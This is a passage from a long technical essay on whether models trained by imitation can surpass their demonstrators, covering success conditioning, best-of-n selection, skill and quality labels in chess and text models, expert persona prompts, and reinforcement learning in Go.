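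It is difficult to group the records by behaviour without also grouping them by luck. Paster and colleagues train one network to assign each record to a group, and another to predict what the environment will do next from the situation, the action and the group. Training rewards the first network when the group helps to predict the player's actions and penalises it when the group helps to predict the environment. If a group contained only successful gambles, knowing the group would reveal the result of the gamble, and the penalty would push the network towards a different grouping.

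Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a target only if the target carries no information about the chance events in the environment. Their proof assumes a perfect imitator that can see the whole history of the attempt. In practice, ESPER also depends on a network that predicts the environment reasonably well, and they say that its training can be sensitive to the settings. Where no chance is involved, each record can be its own group, and ESPER reduces to ordinary conditioning on the return. The two methods performed similarly overall on the simulated movement tasks.

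In 2048, ESPER could win from 30% to 80% of games depending on the target, and its labels matched the levels of the players that had produced the data. So it seems to have picked out the best demonstrator and played about as well. That is useful when a model has learned from a mixture of good and bad players, but it isn't transcendence. A chess rating is also a natural label for training, because it averages over many games and so removes much of the luck from a player's record.

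Rawat's simulation shows that plain imitation, which uses no label, can sometimes do as well as methods that condition on a target. A shop has 20 periods to sell 30 items that spoil, and demand is partly random. The training data came from a sensible pricing rule with some noise. Plain imitation earned 96.8% of the best possible income, the Decision Transformer 96.3%, and a simpler network with a target 97.0%.

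When Rawat made 90% of the recorded prices random, the two models with a target fell to about 86%, while the plain imitator stayed at 95% or above. The plain imitator always chose its most likely price, which amounts to a majority vote, so the randomly scattered prices did little harm.

### Thresholds

Russo guarantees that success conditioning never hurts, while Paster and colleagues show that conditioning on a result can fail badly. Both are right, because the guarantee applies only when "success" matches the true aim. If the aim is a high average reward, the label "reward above 90" doesn't match it, because it records only whether the reward passed 90.

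The guarantee still holds if we rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then mark each record as a success with a probability equal to its reward. A record with a reward of 0.6 has a 60% chance of counting as a success. The average success rate equals the average rescaled reward, so raising one raises the other. Russo calls this a faithful reward.

Most developers use a threshold instead. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one gives 1 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. The data contain equal numbers of both.

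| What counts as a success | Probability of the safe action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 50% | 0.45 |
| Faithful label | 67% | 0.50 |
| Reward above 0.5 | 77% | 0.53 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 0% | 0.30 |

A threshold of 0.5 works better than the faithful label because it separates the actions more sharply. The safe action always passes, and the risky one usually fails. A threshold of 0.8 makes the model worse than the data, because only the risky action can pass it, and only by luck.

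Russo proves that the gain from any such substitute label, divided by the gain from the faithful one, equals

√(action-influence of the substitute / action-influence of the faithful label) × correlation

where the correlation is between the actions' success rates under the two labels. In the table, the threshold at 0.5 has a correlation of 1 and multiplies the gain by 1.6. The threshold at 0.8 triples the size of the effect, but the correlation is −1, so the gain of 0.05 becomes a loss of 0.15.

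Russo also simulated 100 arms. One gave a reward of about 0.9 nearly every time, and the other 99 averaged 0.5 but often gave rewards close to 0 or 1. With faithful labels, the probability of choosing the good arm would rise only from 1% to about 1.8%. Moderately high thresholds did much better, since the good arm nearly always passed them and the others often failed. Very high thresholds favoured the arms whose rewards varied most, and lowered the average reward below what it was before.

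In Connect Four and 2048, the player wants to win and the label records wins, so the label and the aim are nearly the same. The guarantee should then hold for a good enough imitator, and the remaining problem is the slow improvement that Russo describes. Luck keeps bad strategies in the training set, but repeated rounds would gradually remove them. In the gambling example, however, a badly chosen target can make the model worse than its data, and further rounds with the same target wouldn't correct it.

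### Best-of-n selection

Developers can also select for success when they use a model, without training it further. In best-of-n selection, the model generates n outputs, a judge ranks them, and the user gets only the highest-ranked one. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. Training the model on the winners would be success conditioning, with success defined as ranking first out of n.

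When a program can check the answer, a model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one solution in ten independent attempts.

For quality that comes in degrees, suppose the outputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let d_n be the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for n = 10. With a perfect judge, the selected output has an expected quality of μ + σ × d_n. If the judge's scores and the true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, the formula becomes

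expected quality = μ + r × σ × d_n

An output that scores one standard deviation above the mean is, on average, only r standard deviations above the mean in quality. The rest of its score comes from the judge's errors. Selecting the highest score therefore favors both good outputs and outputs the judge overrates. The table shows the expected gain in standard deviations.

| Number of outputs | Perfect judge | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
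|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

A judge with r = 0.5 needs nearly 600 outputs to match what a perfect judge gets from 10, so improving the judge often helps more than generating more outputs.

This can be enough to beat the best demonstrator. The four chess players from the start averaged 52.5 together, and Dina, the best of them, averaged 65. Suppose a perfect imitator of the group also averages 52.5, with a standard deviation of 12. Keeping the best of 10 games raises its average to 71 with a perfect judge, but only to 62 with a judge at r = 0.5. Beating Dina's average with 10 games requires a judge with r of about 0.68. At r = 0.5, it takes more than 30 games.

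The same formula applies when results are partly luck. If luck causes half of the variance in results and quality the other half, then r = √0.5, or about 0.71, and the best of 10 by result is on average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in quality. The winner will usually look better than it is, and a second attempt of the same quality will tend to have a worse result.

The formula is least reliable for large n. A judge may agree well with the truth on ordinary outputs but make its largest errors on unusual ones, such as a confident proof with a subtle mistake. Among 1,000 outputs, such an output is more likely to appear and be selected, so the gain can stop growing or reverse as n increases. Quality also may not follow a normal distribution. For example, if the model never produces a winning move in a position, the judge can't select one, no matter how many attempts the model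 makes.

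## Skill and quality labels learned in training

Developers can also label the training data so that the model learns how outputs vary with the label, and a user can later request better outputs by choosing the label. Such labels include the Decision Transformer's target score, a chess player's rating, the web address a text came from, and a judge's grade for a text's quality.

How much a request can achieve depends on whether the label describes the person or the output. Suppose every game carries its player's rating band, s. A perfect imitator that receives the label s then blends only the players in that band:

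p(y | x, s) = Σ_i g(i | x, s) × f_i(y | x)

where f_i is player i's own distribution, as before, and g(i | x, s) is the probability that player i, among those with label s, produced the context x. If Dina is alone in the top band, a request for that band gives a model that averages 65, like her. This beats the data average of 52.5 but not the best demonstrator.

Labelling each training output by quality can let an imitator do better on average than any writer in its data. Suppose a collection of essays has a mean quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best writer averages 60, and a judge labels the top tenth "high". If the judge is perfect, those essays average 67.5, and so does a perfect imitator asked for "high". If the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the average is about 58.8, just below the best writer's. However good the judge is, the imitator's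 average can't exceed the quality of the best essays in the collection.

Quality labels let a model learn from all its training data and still imitate only the good part. With unlimited data, training only on the best tenth would give the same result, but a real model would lose nine-tenths of the text from which it could learn grammar and facts.

### Maia-2

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine separate Maia networks with one. The new network takes the current board and both players' ratings, grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. For each category it learns a list of numbers that changes how it processes the position. It has 23 million parameters and was trained on 169 million games.

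One reason for the change was that the separate networks gave erratic predictions. The network for one rating level might predict the right move, the next a blunder, and the one after that the right move again. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, but only 1% for the old networks.

Maia-2 also predicts human moves slightly better than the earlier Maia networks. Averaged over weak, intermediate and strong players, it matched 53.3% of moves, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. Choosing the best of three earlier networks for each group of players would have given about 52.4%.

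Changing the player's own rating label changed Maia-2's first choice of move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's label did so in up to 6%. The first choice therefore usually stayed the same even after a large change of label, which agrees with the earlier suggestion that players rated 1100 and 1900 mostly find the same moves natural.

Maia-2 puts all chess players rated 2000 or more in one category, because the very best players are hard to model. Its top label therefore produces a blend of everyone in that category, and users can't set it to play like someone rated 2700.

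### What the model still represents at a low setting

A model that plays badly when asked for a low rating may have no internal representation of a threat, or it may represent the threat and still predict the move of a player who overlooks it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which is true of Maia-2.

The researchers defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen or whether a knight attacks two pieces worth more than itself. For each concept they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the network's internal numbers whether the concept is present. Each concept was present in half of its test positions, so guessing would score about 50%. The probes averaged 96% and stayed close to that at all 11 settings. A probe trained at the highest setting was still about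 93% accurate at the lowest.

The researchers then retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which turns 1,024 internal numbers into a score for each move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate version for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. At the lowest skill setting, for ratings below 1200, the share of positions where Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on internal states from the highest skill setting.

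In another test, they amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept without changing the parameters. The share rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

These results fit the earlier argument that predicting a weak player's mistakes may take more skill than the player has. However, they are limited by how Jiao and colleagues chose their positions. They kept only those in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest skill setting, finds the best move at some higher setting and keeps finding it at every setting above that. This guaranteed that its accuracy before retraining was zero at the lowest setting and 100% at the highest. The 14.4% is the average of zero for players below 1100 and about 29% for players from 1100 to 1199.

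The training targets were also moves that Maia-2 chose at its highest setting. So the experiment shows that the model's best play can be recovered from its weak settings, but gives no evidence that the model can play better than it does at its highest setting.

The retrained layers also do not make a stronger chess player overall, because on positions that involved other concepts they did worse on average than the original from the second-lowest band upwards. To use them in a real game, someone would first have to know which concept mattered.

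All 172 concepts can be seen on the current board without planning several moves ahead. Tang and colleagues had used probes to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, and these became more accurate as the rating label rose. The label may therefore change how well the network represents who is winning without changing how well it recognizes simple threats.

### A skill vector in an unlabelled model

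Karvonen found that his blindfold chess model had learned to estimate players' skill, which helps to predict their moves, even though its training data had no ratings. A probe could tell from the model's internal activations whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random parameters.

He then averaged the internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get a skill vector. Adding this vector while the model plays should make it act as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. He also made a skill vector from the probe. The table shows win rates against Stockfish level 0 over 5,000 games, some from the normal starting position and some after 20 random moves.

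| Model and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random moves first | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random moves first | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the usual Elo formula, adding the vector raised the larger model's rating by about 230 points in games that began after random moves, but by only about 23 in games from the normal start. Subtracting it in those games lowered the rating by nearly 500 points.

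Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like very weak play, so the model continues the game at that level. The vector counteracts this. It has little to correct in a normal game, because the model was probably already weaker than the average player in its data. His result suggests that a skill request helps most when the context has led the model to play below its ability.

### Quality labels for text

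Language models can learn from labels too. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code, and a program put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. To use the model, they started its output with the "good" marker. The three aims were to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal details such as phone numbers, and to follow a style guide for Python code.

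Labels reduced the average offensiveness score of the model's unprompted samples about 13-fold, from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues also tried discarding the bad text and three other ways of using the scores. Labels gave the best trade-off on offensive text and were among the best on the other two aims, although discarding bad code improved Python style more. The labelled models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard language tests.

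This shows that a label can make a model much better than the average of its training data. But the same scorer supplied the labels and judged the samples, so the model may have learned some of the scorer's errors. Many ordinary writers also meet the experiment's aims without effort. Sentences without insults are common on the web, unlike good proofs, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a model can beat its best demonstrators.

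Later work tried labels that are easy to obtain. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address in front of its text as a rough sign of quality. It tested this on models with 1.6 billion parameters, using 160 billion tokens from each of three web collections. It also reports that putting a well-chosen address in front of the prompt can improve test results and make harmful output less likely. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites a 33% speed-up in training from web addresses alone. This means that the model reaches a given level of performance with less training, which is a different benefit from reaching a higher level.

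Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, where the kind of text in each example was known exactly. Models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at inferring the kind of text from short prompts. With longer prompts, they inferred it about as well and did better on the final task. A likely reason is that a model that always has a label gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words.

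*Introspective X Training* (2026) uses finer labels. It converts a score from 1 to 5 into one of five phrases, from "low" to "high", and puts the phrase in front of the document. Another version replaces the phrase with a written critique explaining the document's score. The paper claims that such feedback improves training at every stage. A critique could be more useful than a score, because texts can be rated "high" for very different reasons.

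### Asking for more than the data contain

To beat the best demonstrators with a rating label, a user would have to request a rating above any in the data. Some chess models can accept such a request. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million Lichess games. Allie learns one list of numbers for a rating of 500, e_weak, and another for 3000, e_strong. For a player rated k it uses the blend

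e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 2500 gives γ = 0.2. A request for 3500 gives γ = −0.2, which is a valid input even though no person has that rating. Monroe and colleagues use the same idea in Maia-3, their model of human play, but its blend runs from 0 to 5000, so a request for 4000 is also valid.

There seems to be no published test of how either model plays at such a rating. The closest evidence is from games Allie played on Lichess with a rating label near the top of the range in its training data. The table gives Allie's performance ratings against opponents rated about 2500. A performance rating estimates a player's strength from game results.

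| System | Rating requested | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1900 | none | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled at temperature 1 | the opponent's | 2136 |
| Allie, always its first choice | 2500 | 2260 |
| Allie with search | the opponent's | 2528 |

Against weak players, Allie played at roughly the level set by its label, with a performance rating of 1134 against opponents rated about 1100. Against the strongest players, it fell more than 350 points below that level when it sampled its moves, and 240 points below when it always played its most probable move. Maia 1900, which was trained on no games by players above its own rating band, did as well as the sampled version of Allie. Maia 1900's performance rating is well above the estimate of about 1800 from the puzzle results, so that estimate was probably too low.

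Search made up the difference. Before each move, the program tried about 50 continuations on average, and more in positions where Allie predicted that a person would think for longer. It judged them by Allie's predictions of who would win, learned from the results of human games. Strong players calculate ahead, and a skill label doesn't give that ability to a network that has to choose a move in one pass.

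If a model plays below the level of a skill label that appears in its training data, a higher label seems unlikely to make it play much better. A request for a rating of 3000 might still bring out a little more of what Allie had learned than a request for 2500. But this extrapolation depends on a regular trend, and in Maia-2 the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the rating in only 27% of positions. A request that goes too far can also break the model. When Karvonen added too large a multiple of the skill vector, his model produced illegal moves and random characters.

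Another approach exaggerates the effect of a label that the data do contain. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* describes how researchers brought this method, classifier-free guidance, from image generation to text, and investigates it for models trained with labels. The program computes the model's probabilities with and without the label and combines them:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × [p(y | label) / p(y)]^w

With w = 1 this is an ordinary request. With w = 2 the log-probabilities move twice as far from those of the unlabelled model. In the earlier chess position, the winning sacrifice has a probability of 20% without a label and 35% with the label "won". At w = 2 it rises to 54%, the same as after two rounds of success conditioning, because for a single choice a weight of w has the same effect as w rounds.

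Guidance can therefore make a model play better than the winners in its data without using a label higher than those in the training data. However, it exaggerates everything associated with the label. That could include a site's house style when the label is a web address, or a judge's mistakes when the label is the judge's score.

Quality labels for text are limited by their top category, as Maia-2 is, since the highest label in *Introspective X Training* is "high". Written critiques have no top category, so a user could describe a better essay than any in the training data. However, the model would have no example of a text that fits that description.

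## Expert personas in the prompt

Rating labels and quality markers work because developers put them in the training data. Users of ordinary chatbots usually have no such label to choose, so many describe an expert instead. They do this with a persona prompt, an instruction such as "You are a leading physicist" placed before the question.

If a model is a mixture of the demonstrators in its training data, naming a physicist in the prompt should raise the physicists' share in its answer. Suppose physicists wrote a tenth of the training answers to some kind of question and were right 90% of the time, while everyone else was right 30% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 is then right 36% of the time. If the words of the persona prompt are nine times as common before physicists' text as before other people's, the physicists' share rises to one half by Bayes' theorem, and the model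 is right 60% of the time.

An expert persona works only if the training text shows who is an expert. Chess records can include ratings, but physicists rarely begin a paper by saying they are leading physicists, and the people who say so on forums may not be typical of the profession. If the persona's words are equally common before expert and non-expert text, the model stays at 36%.

The words in the prompt also have to be associated with correct answers, not just with an expert's manner. Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers, and the models picked up its authoritative tone but not its accuracy. An expert persona might likewise make a model sound more authoritative without making it more accurate.

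Finally, an expert persona helps less if the model already answers like an expert. If a question is so technical that physicists wrote 90% of the answers, the imitator is right 84% of the time without a persona, and the same prompt adds only 5 percentage points instead of 24. Assistants have also had further training on ratings and rewards, so their ordinary answers may already be close to their best.

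Even if all this holds, a persona describes the writer rather than a particular output, as a chess rating describes a player. A perfect imitator would therefore do no better on average than the experts it imitates.

### Tests with an answer key

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The models answered at temperature 0, with and without personas, and a program checked the answers.

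Some expert personas were the same for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology". For others, a language model read each question and wrote three increasingly narrow personas, such as experts in history, in ancient history and in Minoan civilization.

Across models and kinds of persona, expert personas did significantly worse than no persona on at most 22% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best with personas at the middle level of narrowness, improving significantly on 37% of tasks and getting significantly worse on none. With the narrowest personas, Gemma-2-27b did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

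On average, only the two narrower kinds of persona gave a significant gain. A model that had seen the question wrote those personas, so they may have helped by describing the question. For example, telling a model that it is an expert in the properties of the ceiling function also hints at how to solve the problem.

The persona's field mattered very little. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one added about 0.2 percentage points, as did moving from a related field to the right one. If personas worked by drawing on what specialists had written, a law persona should do much worse at mathematics than a mathematics persona.

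Personas lowered performance more reliably than they raised it. The largest Llama and Gemma models generally did worse when the persona had less education, though the graduate-level persona was an exception. Similarly, Karvonen's skill vector weakened his chess model far more than it strengthened it in normal games.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried details that should make no difference. They gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. For each set, they compared the worst result with the result without a persona. The two differed significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points.

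The worst of twelve results will look bad partly by chance, so these figures exaggerate the effect of a typical name. However, irrelevant personas also caused a significant loss on average. The mixture theory doesn't explain why a persona that likes green would make a model imitate weaker mathematicians. Models seem to react to almost any extra sentence, so a small gain from the word "expert" is hard to attribute to expertise.

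The researchers tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant details, and having them answer first and then revise the answer as the persona. This made the models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust, but it generally made smaller ones worse.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found clearer harm on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used personas of a single short sentence, which may partly explain why theirs did less damage.

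Hu and colleagues later compared several methods on more models. The table shows results for three of them, each given a persona that matches the subject. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended requests, and another language model scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
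| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |

Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain all of Llama's 22-point drop. Its accuracy on the social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among MMLU's four options. More likely, the persona led the model to answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

### Tests with a judge

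In the first experiment by Hu and colleagues, long expert personas raised MT-Bench scores in five of the eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, STEM, and extracting information from a text. The largest gain was 0.65 points. Scores fell in mathematics, humanities and coding, and the coding score fell by 0.65 points. The margins of error for a single category are often 0.4 or 0.5 points, so some of these changes may be noise.

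In one of their examples, a model was asked to write an email requesting feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, it wrote two plain sentences and scored 7. With a writing persona, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list of points to comment on, and scored 9. In another example, a model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36 and scored 9. With a mathematics persona, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5.

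Personas also strengthened habits that models learn in later training. With a "safety monitor" persona, the model refused 70.9% of attempts to get harmful answers on one test, up from 53.2%. In two models trained on a stronger model's worked reasoning, every persona, whatever its field, helped with reasoning, coding and STEM. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models benefited from the longer prompt, not from the expertise it described.

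The PRISM system uses a persona's style only where it seems to help. The model answers each practice question with and without a persona, then judges the two answers in both orders. It trains on the persona's answer only if that answer wins both times. A small switch learns to recognise the kinds of question where the persona's answer wins. With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B kept its 71.7% on MMLU and rose from 7.56 to 7.76 on MT-Bench. The method is best-of-n selection with n = 2, and it favours whatever answers the model rates highly as a judge.

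*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them. The table compares prompts with no role, a general expert role, and a detailed role that a search program and a second model picked for each question.

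| Quality | No role | General expert | Role picked for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Up-to-dateness | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.91 |
| Average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost equal because the roles made answers deeper but less clear. Answers with detailed roles were also longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. Roles slightly improved answers when people wanted advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, but made them worse when people wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

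Xiao and colleagues wrote the role prompts to encourage professional terminology, so some of the extra depth comes from the model following the prompt. Accuracy did not improve.

### Why the scores disagree

A persona reliably changes the tone of an answer. Tone doesn't affect a score based on an answer key, but it can raise the score from a judge that reads the whole answer, even when the answer is no more correct. Sometimes the change in tone is a real improvement, because a tactful email is better than a blunt one and a worried patient may need careful advice.

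But judges also reward the signs of expertise for their own sake. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists technicality, depth and linguistic complexity, but also readability, among the qualities that language-model judges favour. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes judges that prefer longer answers even when these are less clear or accurate, and cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a judge might score an answer higher for mentioning research or experts' names, even if the references are irrelevant or invented.

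Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have favoured length, structure or professional terminology. An expert persona encourages several of these features, so their depth scores are weak evidence that the model knew more when it played an expert.

These experiments mostly used small or older models, and all of the models were instruction-tuned. For such a model, "You are a physicist" is an instruction to follow as well as a clue about who is writing. The results are therefore better evidence about whether personas help users of assistants than about whether a pure imitator would respond as the theory predicts.

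### Personas for research ideas

Systems that automate research already use personas. The prompt for generating ideas in *The AI Scientist* (2024) begins "You are an ambitious AI PhD student". *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) uses a language model to generate researcher personas with different expertise and ways of thinking, so that its agents approach problems differently.

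There seems to be no published test of whether asking a model to be a named scientist produces research ideas that turn out better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues left research ideas out of their experiment because they have no clear right answer. The closest evidence is about originality, variety and judged creativity, mostly in other tasks.

The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) reports that telling a model to "act as a scientist" significantly raised its originality on psychologists' tests of creativity. These tests don't measure whether a research idea is true or worth pursuing.

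*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) found no overall benefit from personas in teams of GPT-4.1 agents. Teams whose members had different personas scored 0.267 for creativity, against 0.269 for teams without personas. The persona teams' ideas were less novel (0.480 against 0.541) but more useful (0.585 against 0.534). If the same is true of research ideas, personas would push a model towards safer proposals.

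*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared the variety of ideas from GPT-4o and from people. GPT-4o proposed ten fitness products in each of many separate sessions. Sessions without a persona tended to repeat the same ideas, because every session draws on the same mixture of knowledge, while each person knows a different small part of the world.

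Their explanation fits the mixture theory but leaves out the claim about skill. They write that "a persona is a sampling cue, not a transfer of human cognitive ability". On this view, it doesn't matter how creative Steve Jobs was. They predicted that famous innovators would work worse than randomly chosen ordinary people, because texts often mention famous innovators together and their names may lead the model to similar outputs.

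Ordinary personas made the sessions differ more from one another, but they also made the ideas within a session more alike, because the persona stays in the context and influences every idea. Deng and colleagues countered this by having the model write short titles, revise them to differ more from one another, and then expand them. With both methods, the model's ideas were more varied than people's. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) adds that the set of personas that best represents a population does not necessarily produce the widest range of ideas.

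Another problem with using a famous scientist's name is that much of the text containing it is by journalists, biographers and admirers, so the name may call up their picture of the scientist more than the scientist's judgement. A name in a prompt also adds no training, and even training on a person's own work may not be enough. The ten chess models that Frisoni and colleagues trained on the games of individual grandmasters still played far below them.

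Variety can still improve results if someone selects the good ideas. Suppose a model's research ideas have a mean quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality keeps the best of ten. By the formula for best-of-n selection, the chosen idea averages 57.7. If personas raised the standard deviation to 15, it would average 61.5. With a judge at a correlation of 0.2, personas would raise the average only from 53.1 to 54.6, and if they also lowered the mean by two points, the result would be slightly worse than without personas. More varied topics don't guarantee a wider spread in quality, and the experiments on variety don't show that personas widen it.

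## Reinforcement learning on outcomes

Unlike a persona prompt, reinforcement learning on outcomes changes a model's parameters. The model tries a task many times, a test or game result scores each try, and training makes the tries that scored above average more likely. The updated model then tries again. Success conditioning is one conservative step of this kind. Small gains add up over many steps, and the model can come to produce outputs that were rare or absent in the data it first imitated.

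### The update

Imitation training adjusts the parameters in the direction that increases log p(y | x) for the recorded move y. In reinforcement learning, the model samples y itself, and the adjustment is

step size × (r − b) × the direction that increases log p(y | x)

where r is the reward for the attempt and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. After a better-than-average attempt, r − b is positive, and the model in effect imitates itself. After a worse one, the sign flips and the attempt becomes less likely. Nothing in the formula refers to a human move.

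Take the earlier chess position, with castling, the pawn push and the sacrifice at 50%, 30% and 20%, and win rates of 50%, 40% and 100%. Suppose the model holds one number for each move, and computes the probabilities by exponentiating the numbers and dividing by their total. A win earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Averaged over many games, one update changes the number for move i by

step size × p_i × (win rate of move i − average win rate)

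With a step size of 1, the logit for castling changes by 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.57) = −0.035, the pawn push's by −0.051 and the sacrifice's by +0.086. The probabilities become 49%, 29% and 22%, and the model now wins 58.2% of its games instead of 57%.

| Updates | Probability of the sacrifice | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 57% |
| 1 | 22% | 58% |
| 5 | 34% | 65% |
| 10 | 58% | 78% |
| 20 | 86% | 93% |

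Five updates achieve about as much as one round of success conditioning, and the rest go well past it.

The size of each change depends on p_i, so the probability of a rare winning move rises slowly at first. In the earlier example of a winning move that one player in a thousand finds, the model needs about 1,000 updates to go from playing it once in a thousand games to twice. In practice, early progress also depends on luck, because fewer than one in ten batches of 100 games contain the move, and an update can't reward a move that doesn't appear.

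Real updates are noisy because they use a limited number of games. At this step size, a single lucky win with the pawn push would raise that move's probability from 30% to 41%, although it is the worst of the three moves. Developers therefore average over many attempts and limit how far each update can move the model. Russo points out that the limit in TRPO, a standard method, penalises the model for dropping actions it used to take, so the model keeps trying alternatives for longer.

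Small changes at each step can make a large difference to a whole game or proof. Suppose a win requires ten good choices in a row, and people make each one 20% of the time. The whole sequence then occurs about once in ten million attempts, so it probably isn't in the data. If training raises each choice to 86%, the sequence occurs 22% of the time. Training can do this if each good choice improves the chance of winning on its own. If only the full sequence earns a reward, the model will almost never get a reward to learn from.

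### Go

The board game Go allows a clean comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning because the AI company DeepMind used both. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict strong players' moves, using about 30 million positions from games on an online server. The network predicted the player's move correctly in 57.0% of test positions.

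A copy of the network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one. It didn't look ahead, but it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

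However, the full AlphaGo program, which combined networks with search, played better when the human-trained network suggested the moves to explore than when the stronger reinforcement-trained network did. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The stronger network was still useful, because its games provided training data for another network that estimated who was winning.

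AlphaGo could also find moves that people rarely play. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, it made a move that DeepMind estimated a person would choose one time in 10,000. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. Before each move, it explored 1,600 continuations, and its network then learned to predict both the move this search preferred and the winner of the game. The network was therefore imitating its own search, which played better than the network alone. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

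The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program was already beating the human-trained one after 24 hours of training.

Search accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength. A larger version, which trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Go suits reinforcement learning on outcomes unusually well because the rules determine the winner and a computer can play millions of games quickly. The learner also plays an opponent about as strong as itself, so it wins roughly half its games even when both players are terrible.

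### Does it add ability to language models?

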